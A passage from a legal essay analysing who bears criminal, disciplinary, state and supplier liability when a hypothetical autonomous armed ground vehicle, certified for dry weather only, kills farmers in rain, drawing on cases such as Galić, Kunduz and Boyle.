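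How much this matters depends on what the vehicle can learn. Learning to drive through mud more efficiently poses little danger to civilians, but it could be disastrous if the vehicle learns that men near a certain crossroads are usually fighters. The ICRC requires a new review when learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, and it warns that a weapon whose functioning can change during an attack may be indiscriminate by nature. Buchan does not go so far, but accepts that reviewers may have to confine unpredictable systems to stable surroundings or require direct human control at all times.

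A state could avoid most of the problem by freezing the targeting software before each mission. The vehicle could still record data for engineers at base, and any improvement would reach the field as an update after testing and, where necessary, legal review. The captain would need to check that the certificate covers the installed version. If the vehicle comes back from the workshop with version 4 but the certificate names version 3, the captain may have no reliable test evidence for version 4, even in dry weather on level ground.

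## The commander's criminal and disciplinary responsibility

Suppose that reviewers tested the armed ground vehicle in rain, found that it mistook 5% of civilians for combatants, and approved it for dry weather only. A captain's unit uses it in a farming valley, rain falls, and the vehicle kills three farmers. The captain's liability depends mainly on what the captain knew, and there are four versions to compare:

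- The captain had an order setting the weather limit and sent the vehicle out in heavy rain anyway.
- The captain had the order but misread the forecast and expected a dry morning.
- Nobody told the captain about the limit, which stayed in a classified review.
- The captain authorised a patrol in dry weather. After the rain began, the operator, a sergeant who knew the limit, activated the vehicle again, and the captain did not notice.

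Three bodies of law could apply. The law of war crimes punishes people for their own unlawful attacks. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Military discipline punishes soldiers who disobey orders or neglect their duties, even if no one has committed a war crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try war crimes, but a soldier's own country usually has the first chance to prosecute.

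| Version | War crime by the captain | Command responsibility | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the limit | Possible where recklessness is enough; much harder to prove at the ICC | Only if the vehicle counts as a subordinate | Disobeying an order |
| Misjudged the weather | No, if the mistake was honest | Only if the vehicle counts as a subordinate | Neglect of duty, if the captain was careless |
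| Never told | No | Only if the vehicle counts as a subordinate | Usually none for the captain, but possible for whoever should have passed on the limit |
| Sergeant exceeded the limit | No | Possible, if the sergeant committed a crime | Disobedience by the sergeant; neglect by the captain, if supervision was careless |

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the ICC, covers "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians, even if nobody is hurt. Article 30 of the Statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Under that article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary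 course of events".

A captain who sent the vehicle to kill farmers would be guilty under either treaty. But the captain who ignored the limit was targeting fighters and accepted the danger to farmers. This is recklessness, which means foreseeing an unjustified risk of harm and taking it.

In the 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes negligence. It also accepted that an indiscriminate attack may qualify as an attack on civilians. The ICRC's commentary on Article 85 takes the same view of recklessness, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though some scholars still dispute it. In the 2004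 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the tribunal held that people who order an act must be aware of a "substantial likelihood", not just any risk, that a crime will result.

The ICC has set a higher threshold. Its judges excluded recklessness in their 2012 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, and in the 2014 judgment on Germain Katanga they required the accused to be virtually certain that the consequence would follow. Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, write that the Statute's drafters chose this high threshold deliberately. Some scholars argue, however, that "intentionally" in Article 8 sets its own standard, which could cover a person who accepts a high probability of unlawful harm. Bo and colleagues treat that question as open.

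The Galić judgment and the ICC's rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two courts were interpreting different texts. The Yugoslav tribunal relied on the Protocol's word "wilfully", whereas the ICC has to apply Article 30. A reckless attack can therefore be a war crime under the Protocol even if the ICC can't punish it. Whether a national court can convict the captain for recklessness depends on which wording the country has adopted.

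Operating the vehicle for longer can raise a substantial likelihood to a virtual certainty. Suppose, as in the earlier patrol example, that 20 civilians pass its sensors each hour and that its errors are independent.

| Time in the rain | Civilians who pass | Expected number attacked | Chance of at least one attack on a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 1 | 64% |
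| 5 hours | 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

A captain who knows these figures and plans to use the vehicle in the rain for five hours is virtually certain that it will attack a civilian. A captain who plans to use it for one hour has arguably accepted a substantial likelihood of such an attack, and one who plans to use it for ten minutes may meet neither standard, though all three break the same order.

Even a commander who is virtually certain that civilians will be hit might not be convicted of directing an attack against them. A commander may lawfully bomb an ammunition depot knowing that the blast will kill a civilian next door, provided that the harm is not excessive. The captain's lawyers would say that the farmers were likewise incidental victims of an attack on fighters. The prosecution would answer that the vehicle aimed at the farmers themselves, and that the captain knew it would aim at some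 civilian.

The prosecution could instead charge the captain with a separate Article 8 crime, launching an attack in the knowledge that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Five dead farmers for two or three fighters might be clearly excessive. But the Protocol's equivalent also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive. The Galić reading of "wilfully" does not remove that requirement, and it helps the prosecution mainly with the charge of attacking civilians.

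Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty makes it a separate war crime to breach the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants by attacking indiscriminately, and neither makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions. A court can still treat neglected precautions as evidence that an attacker meant to hit civilians. Sending the vehicle out in forbidden weather would be such evidence, but a captain who also set a tight boundary and posted a lookout could cite those precautions as a strong rebuttal.

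### An honest mistake and a missing warning

The captain who misread the forecast did not know that the vehicle would be operating in rain. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes liability when a mistake of fact negates the mental element. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that a commander made an absurd one. The Galić standard also excludes negligence.

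The case is different if the captain merely hoped for dry weather. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of an hour's rain, and the vehicle had a 64% chance of attacking a civilian in that rain, the captain accepted a risk of about 45% that such an attack would happen. That may be a substantial likelihood, but it is far from virtual certainty. The prosecution would want to know which forecast the captain read and when.

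The captain's conduct after the rain starts also matters. If the captain sees rain on the vehicle's camera, has a working radio link and leaves the vehicle running, the captain has chosen with full knowledge to do nothing. Bo and colleagues report that it is unsettled whether a person can commit a war crime by failing to suspend an attack. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches (its most serious violations) that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute's drafters considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one.

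If nobody told the captain about the limit, there is normally no case for direct liability. Soldiers cannot retest every weapon, and Bo and colleagues accept that soldiers may assume the developers and testers acted in good faith. There may be a case if the captain learned of the danger another way, for instance by seeing the vehicle aim at a woman with a hoe during an earlier rain shower.

Critics of autonomous weapons call cases like this an accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) notes that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved had neither intent nor knowledge. The article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares such accidents to human soldiers' mistakes. The comparison is fair with regard to the captain's guilt, since a gunner who shells a farmhouse because of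 a faulty map is not a war criminal either. But the gunner's mistake produces one attack, while a missing weather limit can produce a wrongful attack every hour, in every unit that has the vehicle.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, compares an autonomous weapon's first unforeseen action to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray. The first accident may break no law, but it obliges commanders to investigate. A commander who keeps using the weapon in the same way can hardly call the next accident unforeseeable. Miller adds that if a higher headquarters gave a captain a wrong assessment of the weapon, the higher commander may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly.

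### The sergeant's attack

In the fourth version the captain did not launch the fatal attack, so any criminal liability has to come through command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander with effective control over forces that commit crimes. The commander is liable if the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control and two further conditions are met:

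- the commander knew of the crimes, or in the circumstances "should have known" of them, while they were under way or imminent;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation.

Article 86 of the Protocol has a narrower knowledge requirement, under which a superior must have known of the subordinate's breach or have had information that should have enabled the superior to conclude that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it. The Yugoslav tribunal's statute similarly required that the superior "had reason to know". As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the Blaškić appeal judges refused to read those words as "should have known". They required that information giving notice of the offences was actually available to the superior.

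Suppose the vehicle sent the captain's terminal a message reading "rain detected, weapon active", and the captain did not open it. In an earlier appeal, over the Čelebići prison camp, the Yugoslav tribunal held that superiors need not have read the information if it was available to them, so the message would probably count as notice. If the vehicle sent nothing, that standard would probably protect the captain. Malik and colleagues see this as a general problem, because a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before it does harm. Article 28 is stricter, since ICC judges have read it as a duty to find out what one's forces are doing. A captain who had not checked on the patrol for three hours could therefore be liable even without a message.

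The prosecution must still prove that the sergeant committed a crime, which may be harder. The "should have known" test lowers the standard for the captain but not for the sergeant, who probably also wanted to hit fighters and accepted the risk to farmers. If the ICC does not treat such recklessness as a war crime, the captain is not liable on the usual reading of Article 28, because the sergeant committed no crime that the court can punish.

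The Protocol is more flexible, because Article 86 covers any "breach" by a subordinate and provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be". An indiscriminate attack breaches the Protocol regardless of the sergeant's state of mind. The captain who left the message unread could therefore face discipline under Article 86 even if nobody had committed a war crime.

Which measures are reasonable depends on what the captain was able to do. A captain who had repeated the weather limit before the patrol, required the sergeant to report each activation, and checked the log at the end would have a strong defence. The duty also continues after the event. If the captain finds three activations in the rain on the log and deletes them, it no longer matters much that the captain did not know about them during the patrol.

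### Whether the vehicle can be a subordinate

In the other three versions, the captain activates the vehicle personally and no human subordinate does anything wrong, so command responsibility could apply only if the vehicle itself counted as the subordinate. Prosecutors would find treating it as one attractive because "should have known" is a negligence standard, which could cover the captain who misread the forecast and perhaps even the captain whom nobody told.

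In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a weapon can be a subordinate. They write about malicious software that chooses its own targets on a network, but their reasoning would extend to a ground vehicle. They argue that soldiers, who also make their own decisions, count as subordinates because a system of command directs, monitors and corrects them. An autonomous weapon works within the same system. Its commander controls it by technical means, such as limits on its targets, area and running time, live monitoring, and the power to switch it off.

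The test for both is effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or repress crimes. In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, a commander has such control when able to monitor the weapon and abort its mission. Control is doubtful when the weapon cannot communicate, and absent when the weapon pursues a goal outside its commander's instructions.

They must also explain how a weapon can commit a crime. One answer is that the weapon can have the necessary knowledge, since it senses its circumstances and its code determines what its actions will do. They prefer to separate the wrongful act from the guilty mind. They argue that a commander who fails to prevent a soldier with a severe mental impairment from killing civilians is still liable, although the soldier lacks the guilty mind. Likewise, a commander who fails to prevent a weapon from attacking civilians can be liable even if the weapon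 has no guilty mind. They regard command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, not for a share in somebody else's crime.

The answer based on the weapon's knowledge fails in the ground-vehicle case, where rain causes the vehicle's software to classify a farmer as a combatant. A human soldier who honestly made the same mistake would have committed no war crime, so attributing a soldier's knowledge to the vehicle does not establish one. The argument therefore depends on counting the wrongful act alone as the crime.

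Critics reject the comparison with soldiers altogether. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, holds that superior responsibility requires a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon is of a different kind. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, points out that the law requires commanders to make subordinates aware of their legal obligations and to discipline them, and that neither is possible with software. Article 28 refers to "forces", and in Kgomosotho's view the vehicle is a tool those forces use. Bo and colleagues describe a further objection, that command responsibility requires an offence with which someone could be charged, and such an offence requires a guilty mind.

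Buchan and Tsagourias could answer the point about discipline, because the duty to repress crimes includes withdrawing a defective weapon or having it reprogrammed, which stops further harm at least as well as punishing a soldier does. The point about guilt is harder to answer, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, which the Statute defines partly by their mental element.

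Their theory would also treat similar cases differently. A captain who carelessly orders artillery fire on a school, believing it to be a barracks, commits no war crime at the ICC. Under their theory, a captain who was equally careless in activating the vehicle could be liable, simply because the weapon chose the target. The requirement of effective control weakens the defence one might offer, that using a weapon that is hard to predict justifies stricter liability. It makes liability least certain for a captain who sends the vehicle out with no radio link, which is arguably the more dangerous choice.

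The critics have the better reading of Article 28. Kgomosotho concludes that the right framework is the direct liability of the people who use or program the weapon. Under that framework, the captain who misread the forecast did not commit a war crime, and only a change in the law would alter that.

Buchan and Tsagourias still propose a useful standard of care. They say a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment for which it is untested or in which its behaviour is unpredictable. This comes close to a duty to stay within the certified operating conditions. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) objects that commanders often lack technical expertise. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept this as an excuse, because responsible commanders learn what their weapons can and cannot do. Military discipline can enforce such a standard without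 treating the vehicle as a soldier.

### Disobedience and neglect of duty

A commander can be charged with a disciplinary offence even if no civilian died and the commander did not intend to harm one. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice covers violating a general order, disobeying another lawful order, and dereliction, which means failing in one's duties wilfully or through neglect. Ignorance of a general order is no defence, but for other orders the prosecution must prove that the accused knew of the order. For dereliction, it is enough that the accused reasonably should have known of the duty.

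The captain who ignored the limit is plainly guilty of disobedience, even if the vehicle had hit nobody. The captain who misread the forecast did not mean to disobey, so dereliction fits better. Relying on the previous evening's forecast when a newer one was available might be neglect, but relying on a current forecast that proved wrong would not be. The charge is easier to prove if the order reads "do not activate if any rain is forecast within two hours" than if it reads "good weather only".

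The liability of a captain whom nobody told about the limit depends largely on how headquarters issued it. If it appeared in a valid general order that was lost among hundreds of others, an American captain could be guilty without having seen it. British law is less strict about such orders. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, contravening a standing order is an offence if the person knew of the order or could reasonably be expected to know of it. If the limit stayed in a classified review, the captain did not disobey an order, and investigators should look for the officer whose job was to pass it on.

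The sergeant who reactivated the vehicle in the rain disobeyed an order. Whether the captain neglected a duty depends on how much supervision the unit's procedures required. If they required a check every 30 minutes and the captain made none for three hours, the prosecution can show neglect of duty with little discussion of the law of war.

Some cases fall between discipline and war crimes. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish soldiers who commit certain war crimes negligently, and that ordinary American offences covering negligent deaths could apply to some conduct in war. However, lawful combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for acts of violence that comply with the law of war. That immunity protects the captain only if the attack was lawful, so a court would first have to decide whether sending the vehicle into the rain made the attack unlawful.

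### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The attack killed 42 people, including patients and staff. US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016.

The investigators found that the crew had meant to attack a building several hundred metres away, which the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Its data link then failed, so it could not receive the list in flight. After the crew moved away from what they took to be a missile threat, the coordinates they had received led their sensors to an open field. They chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description. Before firing, they passed its coordinates to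 their headquarters, which had the list but did not notice the match.

The report found that personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none of them knew they were striking a hospital. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

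MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and the destruction of a protected hospital, and repeated its call for an independent inquiry. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch replied to Votel that a war crime need not be deliberate, because courts had convicted people for reckless acts, which is the same point disputed over Galić. But even under the broader standard, a prosecutor would have had to show that someone foresaw that the building might be protected and fired anyway. The published findings describe people who failed to check, which is closer to negligence.

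The crew were in much the same position as the captain whom nobody told, because they did not have the list that included the protected site. Their headquarters had the list but failed to apply it. The armed forces could discipline the crew, the headquarters staff and the general for different failures, whereas a criminal court would have needed to find a guilty mind in at least one person. But the armed forces were judging their own members, mostly through administrative measures, without a public trial at which anyone could test the evidence. A similar response to the farmers' deaths might correct the unit's procedures and still leave the families thinking that nobody had been held responsible.

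### Written limits and deliberate ignorance

A written limit makes it easier to prove what a commander knew. Bo and colleagues report the view that using a weapon outside the circumstances its legal review authorised can be evidence of the user's intent or knowledge. Massingham and McKenzie propose that armed forces record how they distribute review findings, so that investigators can establish what a particular commander received. A captain who signed for a card stating the weather limit could not plausibly claim not to have been told about it.

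But the card proves only that the captain knew of the limit. To show recklessness, the prosecution must prove that the captain foresaw the danger to civilians, and a card that reads "dry weather only" is weak evidence of that. The captain could say that the limit seemed meant to protect the electronics. A card that reads "in rain, mistakes about one civilian in 20 for a combatant" rules out that answer. Such figures would therefore help prosecutors prove recklessness, as well as helping commanders decide whether to use the weapon. Massingham and McKenzie note that records can also clear people. A captain who followed every line of the card has good evidence of having acted properly.

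Under the ICC's standard, a captain who does not know that the vehicle mistakes farmers for fighters cannot be virtually certain that it will do so, which gives a cynical captain a reason not to read the card. Staff officers could also protect a commander by keeping the test results in an annex that the commander never opens. Judges may treat a deliberate refusal to look as evidence of knowledge, since people seldom avoid a document unless they suspect what is in it. They could draw that inference about a captain who said "don't show me that", but hardly about one who was busy and left the card in a folder.

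A captain has less reason to stay ignorant of the limits where the law punishes people for what they should have known. Dereliction of duty and the British offence both do this, so a captain can be charged for not reading the card. Article 28 applies the same standard to a superior whose subordinates commit crimes. Some incentive remains, because a disciplinary offence usually carries a much lighter penalty than a war crime, and a captain who expects to break the limit may still prefer not to read the card.

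Armed forces can reduce the incentive further by making ignorance difficult. Before each activation, the vehicle could display its limits and error rates, require the captain to enter the current weather and the expected number of civilians, and record the answers. A captain who entered "dry" during heavy rain would struggle to claim a misunderstanding. However, a screen that people dismiss 20 times a week soon becomes a formality, and the experiments on warnings described earlier give little reason to expect it to improve their judgement. A court might then treat the record as proof of the captain's knowledge even if the captain never thought about the rain. Requiring a fresh entry each time, and blocking activation when the entry falls outside the limits, would be better than asking for a click.

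## The responsibility of states, reviewers and suppliers

The state whose army killed the three farmers may owe compensation even if no court can convict the captain. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The International Court of Justice treats this responsibility as customary law, so it also binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

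### When a captain disobeys

If a government approves a vehicle for dry weather only and a captain disobeys orders by deploying it in wet weather, the captain's conduct is still an act of the state. Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, attributes to the state the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity, "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The Articles are not a treaty, but Bo and colleagues note that lawyers widely regard them as customary law. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its troops' conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not the soldiers had disobeyed orders.

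The vehicle's autonomy makes no difference at this stage. Malik and colleagues rely on Article 4 of the same Articles, which treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own. An army is a state organ, so nobody has to show who or what fired. They warn against using Article 8, which covers private groups under a state's control and requires strict proof that the state controlled the particular operation.

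However, a state is liable for a death its weapons cause only if it also breached an obligation. According to Bo and colleagues, the law of state responsibility does not itself require fault, but the rule allegedly broken may. Some lawyers read the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" as covering only deliberate attacks. The proportionality rule concerns harm that the attacker should have expected. If the captain ignored the weather limit and knew that farmers were in the fields, the attack was probably indiscriminate, which would make the state responsible. If the captain relied on a sound forecast that proved wrong, the attack itself may have broken no rule.

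The case is harder when nobody told the captain about the limit. The captain did not know that rain raised the error rate to 5%, but the reviewers did, and both work for the same state. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective, since many officials carry out a state's duties at different stages. On that basis, a court could ask what the state as a whole could feasibly have done to verify the targets, which would include telling the captain the known error rate. The treaties do not address whether a court may combine what different officials knew, but refusing to do so would give states a reason to keep their captains uninformed.

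### No review, a wrong condition and a lost warning

The state may also have failed before the captain made any decision.

| What went wrong | Rule most directly breached | Main obstacle to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The state never reviewed the vehicle | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Showing that a review would have prevented the deaths |
| Reviewers approved use in light rain on weak evidence | Article 36, if they were careless | Showing carelessness when the review is secret |
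| Reviewers set a sound limit, but it never reached the captain | Common Article 1 and Article 80 of the Protocol | Obtaining the records of who received the limit |

A state that skips the review breaches Article 36 even if nobody is hurt, because responsibility does not depend on damage. Bo and colleagues explain that a state may invoke an obligation that protects a group's collective interest, so other parties to the Protocol could arguably demand a review even in peacetime. This claim fails against a state outside the Protocol, because Article 36 is the only duty in Bo and colleagues' list of a state's main obligations that they do not classify as customary.

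Compensation also requires a causal link. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it. A state that never reviewed the vehicle could similarly argue that its reviewers would have tested it only in dry weather and missed the problem.

Suppose instead that reviewers approved the vehicle for light rain after ten clean encounters in drizzle. Ten clean encounters are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If a captain stays within this condition and the vehicle kills three farmers, the captain has still done what the state asked. Article 36 requires the state to "determine" whether the weapon is lawful, which is better read as a duty to review carefully than as a guarantee that the answer is correct. The state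 would not be in breach if its reviewers tested thoroughly and still reached the wrong answer, but it probably would be if they relied on ten encounters.

The claim is strongest if the captain was never told about a well-founded operating limit. Every state has a duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and the causal link is direct, because a captain who had known the error rate would probably have kept the vehicle back.

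### What the families could obtain

A responsible state must stop a continuing breach, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. For the vehicle, that could mean ending patrols in rain, reissuing the limit and paying for the deaths. But the claim normally belongs to the farmers' state, which may be an ally of the army that killed them and may prefer not to pursue the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and joining the Protocol does not count as acceptance. Even a successful claim can be slow. Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and was awarded $325 million in 2022, of which $225 million was for harm to people.

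Families who sue on their own behalf have had mixed results. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz that killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016. It held that international law gave them no direct right to compensation and that German law on official liability did not cover combat abroad. In 2022 a district court in The Hague found the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why its forces considered it a military target.

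The American law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims over wartime combat and injuries suffered abroad. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military offered condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, without admitting legal liability.

### Does state responsibility close the gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the killings an autonomous weapon might commit. He reasoned that the programmer cannot foresee them, the commander does not choose them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. West (2024), a Canadian law professor and former armoured officer, replies in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that command and state responsibility are sufficient. West thinks it is more useful to settle what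 commanders need before they can accept liability for a system, and names predictability, training and discipline.

West's reply works well when the vehicle has left its certified operating conditions. Somebody in the state set the limit and knew the reason for it, so the captain, the staff or the reviewers have usually committed a breach. The reply works less well when the vehicle stays within properly tested conditions and kills a farmer through an unforeseen error. The state is answerable for the vehicle's conduct, but that conduct may not have breached any obligation. Bo and colleagues identify the difficulty of distinguishing accidents from breaches as one of the main problems that autonomous weapons create.

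Repeated use narrows this remaining gap. At the dry-weather rate of 0.2 wrongful attacks an hour assumed earlier, an army that runs the vehicle for 100 hours should expect 20. The army can hardly call that total unforeseeable, even though nobody can predict which farmer the vehicle will attack. Judging each attack separately, as is usual in law, can hide this, so a court should look at the decision to keep using the vehicle as well as at the last patrol.

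The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", which would make states pay for certain harms in war even when no law was violated. Space law provides a precedent. A 1972 convention makes a state that launches a satellite liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978. Armies will resist the idea because the law of war permits some civilian deaths and they do not want to pay for lawful attacks.

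State responsibility can compensate the families in many cases where criminal law offers nothing, provided that a court or government will act on it. But even a generous payment would not satisfy everyone who worries about the gap. Sparrow was concerned with blame, and compensation from a state does not identify a wrongdoer, though in a true accident there may not be one.

### Reviewers and testers

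A reviewer who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to face personal liability. Article 36 binds the state, and no treaty makes a bad weapons review a war crime. Prosecutors would have to treat the review as assistance to someone else's crime. At the International Criminal Court, a person who assists must generally act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would exclude even a reviewer who hid the rain results to meet a deadline. The review may also have happened years before the war, with no connection to any conflict.

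Bo and colleagues accept that someone who develops an autonomous weapon intending to attack civilians could be criminally responsible. An example would be a tester who deliberately widened the target profile to include farmers. They consider it much less clear when the ordinary acts of developers or procurement officials amount to taking part in a war crime.

Domestic law is the more realistic way to address misconduct. An American official who falsified the rain results could be prosecuted for making a false statement, and a company that did so could be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses. Neither remedy would compensate the farmers' families. The families usually could not sue the official for negligence either, because US law makes the government the defendant when federal employees are sued over acts within the scope of their jobs. The government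 can then rely on the exclusions for combat and foreign injuries.

### What a supplier must disclose

The leading American case on suppliers began with a helicopter crash. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine pilot, survived when a training flight came down off the coast of Virginia, but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had defectively designed the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

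- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court added the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise encourage suppliers to conceal any danger that might lose them the contract, since they would still escape liability.

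Suppose an American soldier in civilian clothes is walking near the armed ground vehicle in the rain, and it shoots him. If the supplier knew about the 5% error rate in rain and did not tell the government, which had no other way of knowing, the defence fails. If the supplier did tell the government, this part of the defence succeeds even if the army never told the unit, because the supplier has to warn only the government. The supplier has to disclose only what it knows, so a company that never tested in rain has nothing to disclose. This gives suppliers an incentive not to test, which government buyers can remove by requiring tests in rain.

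The other two elements may be harder for a supplier of machine-learning software to meet. A specification that requires 95% detection leaves the method to the supplier, so a court might doubt that the government approved the feature that failed. If the supplier retrained the software after approval, it would also have to show that the new version met the specification.

The farmers' families would face a further obstacle in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of the passengers on the Iranian airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes had sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the deaths resulted from combat. The incentive that *Boyle* gives suppliers to disclose a weapon's limits is therefore strongest when the likely victims are the government's own personnel.

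### A supplier's own limits

Some suppliers also restrict how military customers may use their products. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

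OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The wording OpenAI published barred the use of its system to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by changing its own policy, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place.

A reviewer acts for the state and records a finding about lawful use, while a company may limit a weapon's use by contract for commercial, ethical or technical reasons and can later waive that limit. If a captain exceeds a contractual limit, the company may have a claim against the government or may withdraw its service, but the breach alone does not make the attack unlawful. The captain does not need to know about the limit unless the army has made it an order.

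The company's reasons can still matter. Anthropic argued, among other things, that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. A government that receives such a warning, particularly with test data, has to consider it in its weapons review and cannot later plead ignorance. Reviewers learn very little from a clause that only says "no use in weapons".

### Allies and buyers

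A state that buys the vehicle is legally responsible for how its forces use it. If the buyer is party to the Protocol, it must still conduct its own review. That review may reach a different result from the seller's because the buyer may have joined treaties that the seller has not, and its farmers may carry different tools.

The seller will often keep its review secret. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft Geneva text encouraged only a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to national security and commercial restrictions. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

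A buyer can learn a weapon's error rate in rain without the source code by asking for test results broken down by condition and making the purchase depend on receiving them. If the seller refuses, the buyer can run its own trials and approve the weapon only for the conditions they cover. If the buyer does neither, the seller's secrecy does not excuse its failure to review the weapon.

The seller has a narrower responsibility. It may share responsibility for a violation if it knowingly helps the buyer commit it, for example by continuing to supply ammunition after learning that the buyer is using the vehicle among civilians in the rain. States disagree about whether common Article 1 also requires a seller to prevent violations by others. If it does, a seller that knows about the rain problem should at least tell the buyer.

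If one ally's drone supplies target data to another's ground vehicle, each state may have reviewed its own machine, but neither may have reviewed the combination. The final Geneva report describes an autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the components of a network may change from one engagement to the next. It also suggests that the new wording could even extend Article 36 to sensors that are not weapons, though it is unclear whether the drafters intended this. A sensible rule for the vehicle's owner is to treat a new source of target data as a change that needs testing.

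### Proving that the vehicle left its conditions

An investigator looking into the farmers' deaths would need:

- the activation record, showing who activated the vehicle, when, for what area and with which target profile and confidence threshold;
- the sensor recordings from before each shot, with the software's classification of each person;
- the rainfall at the vehicle's position, and the forecast the captain saw;
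- the software version in the vehicle and the version named on the certificate;
- the log of the radio link, and the record of who received the weather limit.

Investigators can use the forecast to help show what the captain expected, and the actual rainfall to show whether the vehicle was outside its limit. A weather station 20 kilometres away may have stayed dry during a local storm, so the vehicle's own camera may be the best evidence of rain. Investigators can check the measurements against a limit such as "no more than one millimetre of rain an hour", but not against a vague one such as "good weather".

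Investigators should isolate the vehicle before anybody updates its software. With the original software and the recorded sensor data, engineers can replay the encounter and see whether the vehicle again classifies the farmer as a combatant. If the software learns in the field, they also need a copy of its state at the time of the attack. They need the image as well as the log, because an entry such as "target matched, 93%" doesn't show what the software misclassified as a rifle.

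Investigators need the original test data as well as the evidence from the valley, because showing that it was raining does not prove that rain caused the deaths. If the vehicle attacks 5% of civilians in rain and 1% in dry weather, about four in five of its wrongful attacks in rain would not have happened in the dry. That may satisfy a civil court that asks whether rain was more likely than not the cause. If the true rate in dry weather were 3%, the share would fall to two in five and the argument would fail.

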